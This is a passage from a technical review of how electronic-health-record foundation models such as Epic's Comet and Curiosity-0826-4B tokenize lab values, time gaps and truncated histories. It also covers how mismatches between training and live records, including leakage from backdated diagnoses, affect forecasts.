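All of this follows from the tokenizers' design. Neither Epic report measures how much a unit error changes a forecast, and the effect probably depends on what else the record contains. One wrong creatinine value among 20 correct ones may barely change the forecast, but a missing unit in a laboratory's data feed would affect every result.

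Checks for impossible values catch only some unit errors. Curiosity-0826-4B's tokenizer reads weight in pounds and height in inches, and it removes weights above 1,400 pounds and heights above 108 inches. If a hospital supplies metric values, the tokenizer removes a height of 170 cm because 170 exceeds the height limit, but it keeps a weight of 70 kg as 70 pounds, a typical weight for a child of about ten.

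Training and inference must use the same rule even for values on a bin boundary. This tokenizer puts a systolic blood pressure of exactly 120 in the 110–120 bin. Software with the opposite rule would put this common reading in the 120–130 bin.

### Bins fitted to other patients

A result can also get the wrong token when every unit is correct, as in the example of the diabetes clinic that recomputed the bins for A1c. Let F(v) be the share of training results at or below the value v. Ignoring ties, Comet's bin number is

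k = ⌈10 · F(v)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, F(1.4) is 0.88 and the result goes in bin 9. Suppose a kidney clinic refits the bins to its own patients, who are sicker, so that only 45% of them have creatinine at or below 1.4. The new formula puts the same result in bin 5. In training, bin 5 contained the patient with 0.8 mg/dL, so the model will treat someone with impaired kidneys as someone with healthy ones.

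With the original boundaries, most of the clinic's results would correctly fall in bins 9 and 10, because its patients are sicker than the training population. A developer could easily mistake this pattern for a fault and refit the boundaries. About 10% of results would then fall in each bin, so a check of how often each bin occurs would miss the error.

Fixed clinical thresholds avoid the problem because they don't depend on which patients supplied the data. Curiosity-0826-4B uses them for vital signs, with bins such as 110–120 for systolic pressure.

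### Ten bins or thirty

Equal-frequency bins are narrow where results are common and wide at the extremes. *Representation Before Training* gives the example of potassium at 5.5 and 7.0 mEq/L. Both are too high, and deciles would probably put them in the same bin even though 7.0 is far more dangerous for the heart.

Curiosity-0826-4B's 30 bins are designed to separate such values. The lowest and highest bins each hold 0.1% of results. To set the other 28, Nagarathnam and colleagues divided the part of a bell curve between these two tails into strips of equal width, converted the edges of the strips to percentiles, and found the value at each percentile for each test and unit. Each of the two middle bins holds about 8.7% of results, close to the 10% in each of Comet's bins. Comet's top decile spans nine whole Curiosity bins and part of another.

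The later model predicts laboratory values better than the largest Comet model. Nagarathnam and colleagues compared the two on patients who had just started or changed treatment for diabetes or high cholesterol. Each model simulated the patient's future, and the researchers compared the simulated results from 60 to 120 days later with the real ones. The later model's average error was lower on all four tests, by 18% for LDL cholesterol, 29% for total cholesterol, 32% for hemoglobin A1c and 46% for HDL cholesterol.

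The researchers caution that they can't attribute this gain to the bins. The new model is also four times larger, has a longer context window, uses more types of data and records laboratory results at a different time. The comparison also involves no mismatch, because each model received the format it was trained on.

Some of the gain may come from converting tokens back into numbers. Waxler and colleagues turn a simulated bin into a value by drawing a number uniformly at random from the bin's range. If the top decile for A1c runs from 9% to 15%, the draws will average about 12%, even for a patient whose true result is 9.2%. Narrower bins reduce this error even if the model is no better at forecasting the patient's condition.

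### What retraining on each format can measure

Two studies compare formats more carefully by keeping the data and training method the same. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* uses records of 2 million patients from a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers trained eight models, one for each combination of three choices. The first choice was whether to use one token for both a test and the decile of its result (joint encoding) or separate tokens (split encoding). The other two concerned time and whether to record steps such as ordering a test. The researchers then froze each model and, for each of 74 prediction tasks, trained a simple classifier on the model's internal summary of the patient.

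Joint encoding did better on 73 of the 74 tasks, with a small average AUROC gain of 0.008 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.009). Training also took 39.5% less computation because the sequences were shorter.

To find the reason, the researchers ran a follow-up experiment in which they removed all values and kept only the codes. The two encodings then performed about equally. Adding the values improved the joint models by 0.009 and the split models hardly at all. The joint models kept their advantage when both were given the same number of events, so it did not come from fitting more history into the window. Split models probably benefit less from values because they have to learn what a shared decile token means after each test. For example, a high decile indicates high blood sugar after a glucose test and poor kidney function after a creatinine test.

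The second study, *Representation Before Training*, covers more formats. It trained 156 models on hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, with two architectures and three random seeds for each format. Simple classifiers and regressions then used each model's summary of the first 24 hours to predict 37 outcomes over the next 24. The study scored predictions of numerical outcomes by how well they ranked patients, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

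Fused tokens had their largest effect on heart rate predictions, raising the correlation for a patient's lowest heart rate from 0.445 to 0.694. Among the yes-or-no outcomes, only predictions of dangerously high potassium got worse, with AUROC falling by 0.023.

Using more bins for laboratory values did not consistently improve predictions. The researchers tried 10, 20, 30 and 100 equal-frequency bins, as well as bins arranged around each test's normal range. No alternative differed significantly from ten bins after statistical correction for multiple comparisons. With 100 bins, the models learned the order of the bins and which ones were abnormal, but their predictions were no better.

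The study also tested xVal, which represents every number with the same token and scales that token's internal representation by the value. This preserves more of the number than a bin does, but it performed worse than binning in all eight families of outcomes, with AUROC about 0.05 lower. Blending the two nearest bins made no significant difference.

These results need not conflict with Epic's gains from finer bins, because the two comparisons measure different things. Epic converted simulated bins into numbers and measured the error, which wide bins increase directly. The MIMIC study mostly measured how well a model's internal summary ranked patients, and ten bins may be enough for that. It also used equal-frequency bins, so its 30-bin version put 3.3% of results in the top bin, compared with 0.1% in Curiosity-0826-4B. The 100-bin version is closer to Epic's design at the extremes.

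In both studies the researchers retrained the model for each format, so they didn't measure the effect of a mismatch. Ten and 30 bins can work equally well when each model is trained on its own scheme, but a model trained on 30 would wrongly treat "bin 9" from a ten-bin pipeline as a low result. Neither study ran simulations, so the effect of these formats on generative forecasts is also uncertain.

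### A model with someone else's vocabulary

In one test, *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* applied the Toronto models to adult patients in MIMIC, keeping the weights and vocabulary frozen and training only the final classifiers on the new data. The Toronto vocabulary had no token for 69.8% of the MIMIC events.

The best Toronto model still reached an average AUROC of 0.815 over 13 tasks, compared with 0.842 for the best model trained on MIMIC with its own vocabulary. The drop of 0.027 is surprisingly small given that most events are missing.

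It may understate the harm from a vocabulary mismatch, for at least two reasons. The refitted classifiers could learn to adapt to the damaged input, which a zero-shot forecast can't do. The tasks may also have depended less on the missing events. Ten of the 13 were about abnormal laboratory results, and numeric results must have survived more often than the overall figure suggests, because more than 85% of events without a numeric value were missing.

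The drop also has several possible causes. Both the hospital and the patients changed, from children to adults, and the researchers say they can't separate these effects from the effect of the vocabulary. A cleaner experiment would take the model trained on MIMIC and delete from its prompts every event that the Toronto vocabulary lacks. The patients, hospital and model would stay the same, so any change in the forecasts would come from the missing codes.

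### Converting the whole record to a common schema

Hospitals can reduce these differences by converting their records to a common schema, a shared set of event types, names and units. *Representation Before Training* compares MIMIC's native format with CLIF, a common schema for intensive care. CLIF merges local codes, standardises units and keeps only selected events. The researchers trained six models on each format, using the same intensive care patients and outcomes.

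The conversion cut the vocabulary from 17,752 tokens to 397 and the training data from 685 million tokens to 196 million, yet predictions improved significantly for four of the eight families of outcomes. The largest gain was in numerical predictions of vital signs, whose correlation rose by 0.099. AUROC fell by 0.035 for electrolytes and by 0.009 for organ support, and the other two families did not change significantly. Among single outcomes, AUROC for starting hemodialysis fell by 0.050, so the conversion may have removed useful information about the kidneys.

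CLIF changes the selection of events, their codes and their preprocessing together, so the study doesn't show which change helped. The models were again trained separately, each with its own tokenizer. A hospital that adopted CLIF only at inference would create a new mismatch, because a model trained on native MIMIC records has learned from thousands of codes that the converted prompt no longer contains.

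## Time gaps, long histories and truncated records

In the invented patient's timeline, a single "3–6 months" token separates the office visit from the emergency visit. If a prompt lacks these time-gap tokens, or if software has cut off the start of a long record, the prompt can describe a different patient even when every code and value in it is correct.

### How models write a gap

Comet's vocabulary has 13 time tokens. The shortest stands for 1–5 minutes, and events less than a minute apart have no time token between them. For gaps over six months, the tokenizer repeats a "6 month" token, rounding to the nearest whole number of tokens, so 20 months becomes three tokens. In a simulation, each time token moves the clock forward by the geometric mean of the ends of its range, which for "3–6 months" is √(3 × 6), or about 4.2 months.

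Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, mark time more finely, with a separate token for each number of days up to 1,080 and one "long-term" token for anything longer. They trained their model on records from about 2.6 million patients of a New York hospital system. Real gaps between visits cluster at 7 and 14 days, a pattern that wide bins blur. They also criticise Foresight for marking time with a new age token only when the patient's age goes up, because events 1 day apart and 90 days apart can then look the same. Their own scheme has a similar limit for long gaps, since gaps of four years and ten years share one token.

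Other models attach time to the events themselves. One scheme in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* replaces the usual position numbers (1, 2, 3, ...) with the patient's age in days. Delphi-2M converts the age attached to each event into a set of sine and cosine values.

The table shows how each scheme would write the patient's four-month gap, and an error that could occur in each.

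| Scheme | Four-month gap | Possible error | What the prompt then describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval tokens (Comet) | "3–6 months" | token missing | an emergency visit within a minute of the office visit |
| Day-count tokens (CEHR-XGPT) | one token for about 120 days | token missing | two visits with no interval, which breaks the training format |
| Age in days as position | positions about 120 apart | tokens numbered consecutively | each token one day after the last |
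| Age attached to each event (Delphi-2M) | ages about 120 days apart | ages supplied in years | a 58-year-old who is 58 days old |

A missing time token is hardest to notice in Comet, because two events there normally can have no time token between them. The error also accumulates, so if a source system supplied ten years of visits without usable dates, the patient would not age at all in the input sequence.

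Pang and colleagues argue for separate time tokens over the older method of adding a numerical code for time to the code for each event. Their toy example has two events, x₁ and x₂, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, at times t₁ and t₂. If the events are at most 7 days apart, the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of them is a yes. If they are further apart, it is 1 only when both are. Suppose x₁ = 0 on day 0. A model that receives only the sums x₁ + t₁ and x₂ + t₂ gets the pair (0, 7) whether x₂ = 1 on day 6 or x₂ = 0 on day 7. The correct answers are 1 and 0, so no such model could get both right. A small network can if it receives the interval as a separate input. Pang and colleagues concede that different inputs rarely produce identical sums in the long lists of numbers that real networks use.

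### How much time marks help

Experiments with time tokens have given mixed results. *Representation Before Training* compared them with two alternatives on the first 24 hours of hospital stays. One kept only the order of events, and the other numbered positions in 30-second steps from admission. Both did slightly better than time tokens in all eight families of outcomes, by at most 0.009 in AUROC and 0.019 in correlation. The gains were statistically significant in five families for order alone and in four for numbered positions. Leaving out time tokens also shortened the median input from 93 tokens to 83. In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2025) also got slightly worse results when they added time tokens to models of whole patient histories.

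By contrast, *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling* (2025) found that time information mattered a great deal for disease prediction. Removing the part of its TALE-EHR network that handles time reduced accuracy more than replacing the network's pretrained representations of medical codes with random ones did.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Within one day in hospital, gaps are short and the order of events gives a lot of information about what is happening, whereas a chronic disease develops over years. Simulation also requires the timing of events, because a model that receives only their order can predict that a patient will return to hospital, but not whether that will happen within 30 days.

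As in the comparisons of token formats, each scheme had its own trained model, so these results don't show how much deleting the time tokens from a trained model's prompts would harm its predictions.

### Tokens for years when nothing happened

Delphi-2M's timelines contain only diagnoses, a few lifestyle facts and death, so decades can pass without a token. Shmatko and colleagues fill these gaps with "no-event" tokens. For each person, they draw 20 random ages between 0 and 100, an average of one every five years, and keep those within the person's record.

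The tokens are needed because of how the model handles time. At each token it outputs a daily rate λ for every disease, and the chance of that disease within a year is

1 − exp(−365.25 λ).

Treating the rate as constant is reasonable over a few years but not over several decades. A no-event token lets the model update its rates as the patient ages.

Suppose a man of 60 had his last diagnosis at 45. Without a later token, the prompt ends at 45 and the model outputs the rates of a 45-year-old. If his yearly risk of some disease was 1% at 45 and doubles every ten years, his risk at 60 is about 2.8%. A simulation would also start at 45 and could give him diagnoses in the 15 years he spent without any. Shmatko and colleagues point out that inserting a no-event token at inference gives the risk at any chosen time, so adding one at age 60 would solve the problem.

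Leaving out the earlier no-event tokens is a subtler mismatch. The chance that a 15-year gap contains none of the 20 random tokens is 0.85²⁰, or 4%, so the training data included some gaps like that. For 60 years of a record, the chance is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. A pipeline that never inserts the tokens therefore gives the model a kind of record that was practically absent from training. Nobody has reported how much this changes the forecasts. Shmatko and colleagues found that a standard GPT model trained with regular no-event tokens classified diseases almost as well as the full Delphi design, which suggests that the tokens carry useful information.

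No-event tokens might get lost when a model's software is rebuilt. Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease*, rebuilt Delphi's software to run in a web browser and had to reverse-engineer the data preparation from the published code. Their demonstration model was trained on synthetic patients, and they did not test the effect of no-event tokens.

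No-event tokens may also mean something different in hospital data. Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Transformer*, trained a Delphi-style model on the records of 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a group of 11 hospitals and their clinics. They warn that no-event tokens may be a poor fit for these records, because events are closer together and the network doesn't record care given elsewhere. A five-year gap may therefore mean that the patient was healthy or was treated at a different hospital.

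The timing of lifestyle data can also mislead a model. UK Biobank recorded smoking, alcohol use and body mass index when people enrolled, so every death in the data comes after the tokens for these facts. A model could therefore learn that recording someone's weight raises their risk of death. Shmatko and colleagues moved the tokens by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later, to break this link. They say this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, alcohol and weight in the model.

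### Curiosity's six-month rule

If a patient has no recorded death, Curiosity-0826-4B's tokenizer fills the time from the last medical event to the end of observation with six-month tokens only, and drops any remainder shorter than six months. Nagarathnam and colleagues chose this rule because every other interval token implies that a medical event follows.

Suppose a patient's last visit was ten months ago and a clinic wants a forecast today. Under the rule, the prompt ends with one six-month token and leaves the other four months unwritten. Adding a "3–6 months" token to cover those four months would distort the forecast, because in training the tokenizer wrote that token only to measure the time until the next event, so an event always followed it. The model would give almost all of its probability to a medical event, and nearly every simulation would begin with one today. If 20% of such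 patients really have a visit within 30 days, the model could forecast a visit for close to 100% of them. Forecasts of new diagnoses and tests would probably rise too, since most of them happen at visits.

Another mistake is to apply the rule for gaps between events to the gap at the end of a record. Comet rounds gaps between events to the nearest multiple of six months, and the newer model appears to do the same. Ten months between two visits therefore becomes two six-month tokens, but ten months without events at the end of a record should become only one. Using two tokens there would date the prompt two months in the future.

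Comet has no such padding, so in its training data even a run of six-month tokens was always followed by another event. Adding these tokens to the end of a Comet prompt would imply that the patient will return, though possibly after more time without events.

These effects follow from the tokenizers' rules, but nobody has measured them. Epic's evaluations start their forecasts at a visit or a medication order, where no padding is needed. They therefore provide little evidence about how forecasts would perform at a clinic that runs them for all its patients on the same day, including those it hasn't seen for a year. Even correct padding represents only the absence of recorded events, so it doesn't show that a patient is well. The patient may have died or moved away.

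### Dropping the oldest tokens

Comet's 8,192-token window must hold both the prompt and the simulation. Allowing up to 2,000 tokens for the simulation, for example, leaves 6,192 for the patient's history. When a history is too long, the software removes tokens from the start (left truncation), beginning with the demographic header.

Waxler and colleagues argue that this matches the pretraining data. They are right about a 20,000-token record, which doesn't fit in a training window either. Training must therefore have included later parts of long records without their headers. The model has learned to predict from these fragments and can often estimate age and sex from the remaining diagnoses and drugs.

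The argument is weaker when something other than the window's length causes the cut. If a hospital's interface sends only the last 12 months of each record, a healthy patient's prompt might contain 60 tokens and no header. If most headerless fragments in training came from patients with very long records, the model may associate a missing header with a long and complicated history. This effect would be weaker if Epic's packing software also split short records wherever a window ended, because training would then have included many headerless fragments from healthy patients.

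Trying to keep a header on a truncated record can make matters worse. For example, a patient's record might begin in 2012 at age 52, with its last 6,000 tokens covering 2022 to 2025. If the software puts the original header in front of those tokens, ten years of time tokens are missing, so the events from 2022 onward appear to start in 2012, when the patient was 52. Rewriting the header for 2022 would correct the age but present the patient as new to the health system.

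Other designs avoid parts of this problem. *DT-Transformer* reserves three input positions for sex, smoking and alcohol use and keeps up to 90 diagnoses, each with the patient's age at the time, so truncation can't remove the patient's age. Wornow and colleagues train on one random stretch of each long record per pass through the data. At prediction, they use the most recent stretch of the same maximum length, so training and inference inputs match closely.

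Truncation mostly affects the sickest patients, because they have the longest records. Comparing accuracy on truncated and complete records would therefore mix the effect of truncation with differences between the patients. A fairer test would take complete records, remove the oldest part and run the same model on both versions.

*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a language model. The researchers separated each outcome's own history (the laboratory values and diagnoses that define it) from the rest of the record. Averaged over seven outcomes, the history alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 and the rest alone gave 0.67. They also withheld the history visit by visit for 100 patients per outcome. In 11 comparisons, so little history remained that it predicted worse than the rest of the record. In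 those 11, using both raised AUROC by an average of 0.076 over the remaining history alone, so the rest of the record made up for much of the loss. For Comet, this suggests that cutting old tokens may do little harm when recent ones cover the same condition. Cutting the only record of a condition, such as a cancer treated 12 years ago and never coded again, would do more harm.

### Extending the window

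A longer context window reduces the need for truncation. Nagarathnam and colleagues doubled theirs to 16,384 tokens because simulations over long periods often filled the shorter one. But the new model uses about a third more tokens per patient than Comet, so its window holds less than twice as much history.

Their first attempt, with YaRN, caused the missing visit-end tokens and worse length-of-stay forecasts described earlier. The model encodes positions with RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers inside each token's representation. In a token at position m, each pair rotates by an angle mθ, where the speed θ differs from pair to pair. The angle between tokens at positions m and n is therefore (m − n)θ, which depends on the distance between them. Beyond 8,192 tokens, the slowest pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. YaRN slows these pairs down so that their angles stay within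 the training range over the longer window. When the window doubles, a distance of 6,000 tokens can produce the same angle in the slowest pairs that 3,000 produced before.

Nagarathnam and colleagues call the result catastrophic forgetting of encounter structure. One plausible reason is that the model has to refer back to a start token that may be thousands of positions earlier to close a visit. They did not test this explanation.

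To repair the fault, they went back to the original rotation speeds, so every position in the first 8,192 tokens had the same encoding as in the first stage of training. They then taught the model the new positions by training it on longer windows, first for 1,000 steps and then for one and a half passes through the data. This stage used 435.6 billion tokens, more than the 320 billion of the first stage.

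They don't report how large the error was with YaRN. The final model's average length-of-stay error for adults was 2.77 days, compared with 2.85 for the largest Comet model, but the two models differ in many other ways. The failure still shows that position encoding is part of the input format. If a hospital's software rescaled positions to fit longer records into a trained model, it would change the input even though every token stayed the same.

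### What longer histories add

*Context Clues* is the most detailed study of history length, though newer models have since surpassed the ones it tested. Wornow and colleagues trained 16 models of about 120 million parameters on 2.5 million patients from one academic medical center. They used two transformer designs, GPT and Llama, with windows of 512 to 4,000 tokens, and two designs that need less compute for long inputs, Mamba and Hyena, with windows of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. For each of 14 prediction tasks, they trained a simple classifier on the model's summary of the patient.

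Mamba with the longest window did best, with an average AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.777 for the previous best model, which had a 512-token window. Llama also improved with longer windows, but Hyena got much worse beyond 4,000 tokens. GPT's results were mixed, and its error spiked at some positions late in long records. Replacing its learned position codes with RoPE reduced the spikes.

They also grouped patients by how repetitive their records were and by how much the gaps between events varied. Repetition is common because clinicians copy chronic diagnoses from visit to visit, often for billing. The table shows Mamba's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better.

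| Grouped by | Window | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1,000 | 0.0644 | 0.0790 | 23% |
| Repetition | 16,000 | 0.0605 | 0.0746 | 23% |
| Irregular gaps | 1,000 | 0.0693 | 0.0764 | 10% |
| Irregular gaps | 16,000 | 0.0641 | 0.0723 | 13% |

Wornow and colleagues conclude that longer windows make models more robust to repetition and irregular gaps. On the same patients, the long-window model has lower error than the short-window model in every group, but error rises from the lowest quarter to the highest by about as much in both models. The longer window therefore improves predictions generally without making records with repetition or irregular gaps less difficult relative to others.

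The rise may have little to do with format. Patients with repetitive or irregular records are probably sicker, and the Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. If a model predicts the average risk for everyone, its score rises 13%, from 0.065 to 0.074, when the outcome rate goes from 7% to 8%, even though the quality of the model hasn't changed.

Later results also suggest that more history doesn't always improve predictions. In *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026), accuracy for patients with chronic kidney disease improved at first as the models received more past days, then changed little. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), language models with an 8,192-token limit did much worse on longer records, though these came from different patients than the shorter ones.

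Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues tested repetition more directly. Their main model keeps only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, but they also trained a second version that received every repeat, with a window of 445 tokens instead of 93. Repeats made up 77% of the second version's disease tokens, and about half of them came within 30 days of the previous record of the same disease. The median AUROC for the next new diagnosis fell from 0.871 to 0.857, and forecasts up to three years ahead got worse by similar amounts. In a later test on diagnoses from 2024, the second version scored a negligible 0.005 higher.

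This experiment doesn't measure a mismatch either. A mismatch would arise if a hospital sent repeated diagnoses to the first-occurrence model, which was trained on records that list each disease only once. Repeats would also take up space in the prompt. If 77% of the diagnoses were repeats, the model's 90 places would hold only about 21 different diseases, and older conditions could drop out.

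## Information that was not yet in the record

In historical data, the newest part of a patient's record often contains information that reached the hospital's computers only hours or weeks later. Developers train and test models on these completed records, but a live system has to forecast from whatever has arrived so far.

### Four times for one entry

An entry in a health record can have four different times: when the event happened, when someone recorded it, when its result became available, and when a coder assigned its billing code. These times can be far apart, as in the invented patient's emergency visit. She arrives at 10:00 on a Monday with a fever, and the hospital later admits her under the same visit. At 14:00 a clinician wants to know her risk of needing intensive care.

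| Entry | Happened | Recorded | Result available | Coded for billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Mon 10:10 | Mon 10:45 | Mon 10:45 | never |
| Creatinine | Mon 10:30 (blood draw) | Mon 10:30 | Mon 11:40 | next Tue |
| Procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection | Mon 10:30 (blood draw) | Mon 10:30 | Mon 16:00 | next Tue |
| Chest CT | Mon 12:30 | Mon 12:30 | Mon 15:00 | next Tue |
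| Sepsis | before arrival | Mon 18:00 | Mon 18:00 | next Tue |

At 14:00 the live record contains a blood pressure, a creatinine result and two tests without results. Nobody has recorded sepsis. A year later, a researcher sorts the record by when each event happened and removes everything after 14:00. This version includes the procalcitonin result and the sepsis because both are dated before 14:00, although they were entered later. A forecast from it will probably be more accurate than any the clinician could have had at the time.

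Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, state the correct rule for a forecast at time τ. An event belongs in the prompt only if

t_event ≤ τ and t_available ≤ τ.

Their software converts hospital records into patient events and stores both when each event happened and when it became available. One patient in MIMIC-IV had blood drawn for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission, and the result became available at 48 hours. A forecast made at 44 hours should exclude that result, but a filter that checks only the event time would include it. In MIMIC-IV's 100-patient demonstration set, 71% of timed events became available later than they happened.

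The function f, which turns a record into tokens, also cuts the record off at the moment of prediction. If developers cut the training and test records by the same faulty rule, the two match, and developers can't detect the error from the test score. The mismatch begins when the model runs on live records instead of historical ones.

### Where Epic's tokenizers put results and diagnoses

The two Epic models would produce different historical prompts for the patient at 14:00 (assuming that both vocabularies include these entries).

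| Entry | Live record | Comet | Curiosity-0826-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | value | value | collection marker and value |
| Procalcitonin | drawn, no result | value | collection marker only |
| Billing code for the CT | absent | present | present |
| Sepsis | absent | present | present |

Comet's tokenizer places each laboratory value at the time the sample was collected. Waxler and colleagues chose this so that the sequence follows the patient's clinical state, but they warn that evaluations must take care to use only information available at the time. In a retrospective test that cuts the record at 14:00, a procalcitonin value from a sample collected before then but reported afterward leaks into the prompt and can raise the score.

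In live use, the value doesn't exist yet. The software could preserve the training format by leaving the test out until the result arrives and then inserting it at 10:30. Until then, the prompt would look like that of a patient whose doctors didn't order the test. The last few hours of a live prompt would regularly contain fewer tests than the same hours in training, so a very sick patient might resemble one who needed little investigation. The simulation is also unlikely to generate the pending result, because the sequence has already moved past 10:30.

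In Curiosity-0826-4B, Nagarathnam and colleagues record a test's collection and result separately. They put a marker with the test's name at the time of collection, and the test and its value at the time of the result. A marker without a result is therefore a normal part of the training data, and the model can simulate the result's arrival. This depends on the hospital sending collection times. If a collection time is missing, the tokenizer puts the marker one second before the result, so a pending test is again absent from the prompt.

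Diagnoses are harder to place in time because Epic's data include only the date they were documented. Comet's tokenizer puts a diagnosis directly after the visit header or at midnight on its documented date, whichever is later. The sepsis that a doctor recorded at 18:00 therefore appears at 10:00, eight hours early. Nagarathnam and colleagues do not include the timing of diagnoses in their list of changes to the tokenizer, and they left everything not on the list as it was.

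This placement does no harm if the prompt ends at the visit header, because the model must then generate the diagnoses. Waxler and colleagues used such prompts to test whether Comet could predict a new diagnosis, and they avoided starting forecasts later in that visit because of the risk of leakage. Leakage is more likely in their forecasts for patients starting a new drug, because those prompts end at the medication order, usually in the middle of a visit. If a doctor orders the drug at 10:15 and records kidney disease at 10:30, the historical prompt includes the kidney disease.

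In training, all of a day's diagnoses came before that day's later tests and orders. A live prompt from the middle of a visit, with several tests and no diagnoses, therefore looks like a visit at which nobody recorded a diagnosis that day. The model would probably give sepsis a very low probability until the simulated clock passed midnight, even if the test results suggested it. This is an inference from the placement rule, and neither Epic report measures the effect.

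Placing events late when their exact time is uncertain avoids the leak. Nagarathnam and colleagues do this for deaths, which have only a date in the data, by putting the death token at the last instant of the day. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 79-million-parameter model that simulates intensive care stays, places the visit's diagnoses at discharge. Only diagnoses from the patient's problem list before admission appear earlier. As a result, the model never receives a working diagnosis that the doctors already had.

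Billed procedures raise the same issue. Comet's tokenizer places them at the time the procedure started, although billing staff may enter the codes days later. These codes include level-of-service codes, which describe how complex a visit was. In historical data, a forecast at the end of an office visit could therefore use a code that a live system would not receive until the following week.

Curiosity-0826-4B's rule for vital signs can instead remove information that a live system would have. The tokenizer keeps only the latest reading of each type in each rolling six-hour window. Suppose nurses measure a patient's blood pressure at 10:10 and again at 15:00. If the tokenizer samples the complete record before the record is cut off at 14:00, it drops the 10:10 reading, and the historical prompt contains no blood pressure from this visit. A live prompt would contain the 10:10 reading. But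 in training, a reading survived only if no other followed for several hours, so the model might wrongly expect less monitoring after seeing it. Nagarathnam and colleagues don't say whether the cut or the sampling comes first.

### The primary diagnosis in a length-of-stay forecast

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet's length-of-stay forecasts on 10,000 hospital admissions. Each prompt ended at admission but also included the visit's flagged primary diagnosis. It is unclear from the date alone whether a doctor flagged the diagnosis on arrival or after a day of tests.

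The difference could matter a great deal. For example, two patients may arrive with chest pain, and one turns out to have acid reflux and the other a heart attack. If the prompt includes the primary diagnosis, the model can tell the short stay from the long one before any doctor could have. The supervised models received the same diagnosis, so the comparison with Comet was fair, but all the scores may be inflated.

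A hospital using Comet live could leave the diagnosis out. The prompt would still have a valid format, because the model can generate diagnoses after a visit header, but the published error of 2.85 days would no longer apply. The hospital could instead insert the doctor's working diagnosis, but Comet learned from documented diagnoses and has no token for "suspected", so the prompt would present a guess as fact.

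Nagarathnam and colleagues removed the primary diagnosis from Curiosity-0826-4B's prompts. The newer model's error was still slightly lower than Comet's, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that the diagnosis was useless. The 95% interval around the newer model's error, 2.60 to 2.98 days, also includes Comet's result. Running Comet on the same admissions with and without the diagnosis would show how much the diagnosis contributed, but neither report includes this test.

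### How much backdated diagnoses can change a score

Hospital coders typically assign diagnosis codes after discharge, for reimbursement (*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation*, 2025). The codes don't show when a doctor made the diagnosis. In MIMIC-IV they have no timestamps, so anyone who converts the database into a timeline has to choose a time for them.

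Yang and colleagues measured the effect of recording diagnoses at the time of admission. They used 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients whose stays lasted at least 72 hours, of whom 3.2% died before or within about a day of discharge. They trained logistic regression models to predict these deaths from counts of the codes in each patient's record. They trained one model on records that contained only information available at the time of prediction, and another on records in which every diagnosis from the stay appeared at admission. The table gives AUROC on held-out patients.

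| Hours after admission | Trained and tested on available information | Trained and tested on backdated diagnoses | Trained on backdated diagnoses, tested on available information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

The last two columns use the same trained model and the same patients, so the fall of 0.323 at six hours comes entirely from the change in the records. Most studies of record formats lack this kind of experiment. AUPRC fell more, from 0.654 to 0.071, where random ranking would give about 0.032.

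Backdating made the retrospective score look excellent but produced a worse model. On the same realistic test records, the model trained on backdated diagnoses scored about 0.19 lower at six hours than the model trained on available information. A plausible reason is that the meaning of a code can depend on which stay it comes from. A cardiac arrest during the current stay is a strong sign that the patient will die, but a patient who had one during an earlier stay survived it. The backdated model learned mostly from codes of the current stay but had to rely on older codes when tested.

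The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to Comet. Yang and colleagues moved every diagnosis to the start of a stay of three days or more, whereas Comet moves a diagnosis no earlier than the start of the day it was documented. Their model, a logistic regression on code counts, is also much simpler than Comet, a transformer that simulates the future. But the direction should be similar for any model that relies on codes a live system doesn't have.

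Yang and colleagues also trained a model on records filtered by event time alone, which included laboratory tests whose results were not yet available. On realistic test records, this model came within 0.012 AUROC of the model trained on available information. The models counted codes and ignored values, so the experiment doesn't measure how much Comet gains from a procalcitonin value that arrives too early.

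Leaks can also come from facts that seem like harmless background. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an audit of a model that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death. An earlier version had received the total length of stay along with age and sex. Length of stay is known only at discharge, and longer stays were associated with death. The researchers removed length of stay, excluded undated diagnosis codes and replaced all their earlier results.

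Repairing a dataset in this way requires availability times, and many datasets don't have them. Yang and colleagues found that these times were missing for 11% of timed events in MIMIC-IV, 51% in an extract from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado. Their software treats these events as available as soon as they happened and attaches a warning flag.

### The same patients through a live feed

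Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared historical and live records directly in *Mind the Performance Gap*. Their logistic regression model uses 8,070 yes-or-no inputs to predict which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop an infection with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. They trained it on data from a research warehouse, which usually receives records a day to a week after staff enter them. For live use, they built a separate feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

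The model ran silently on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021. The researchers later extracted the data for the same stays from the warehouse and reran the model on them.

| Records | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

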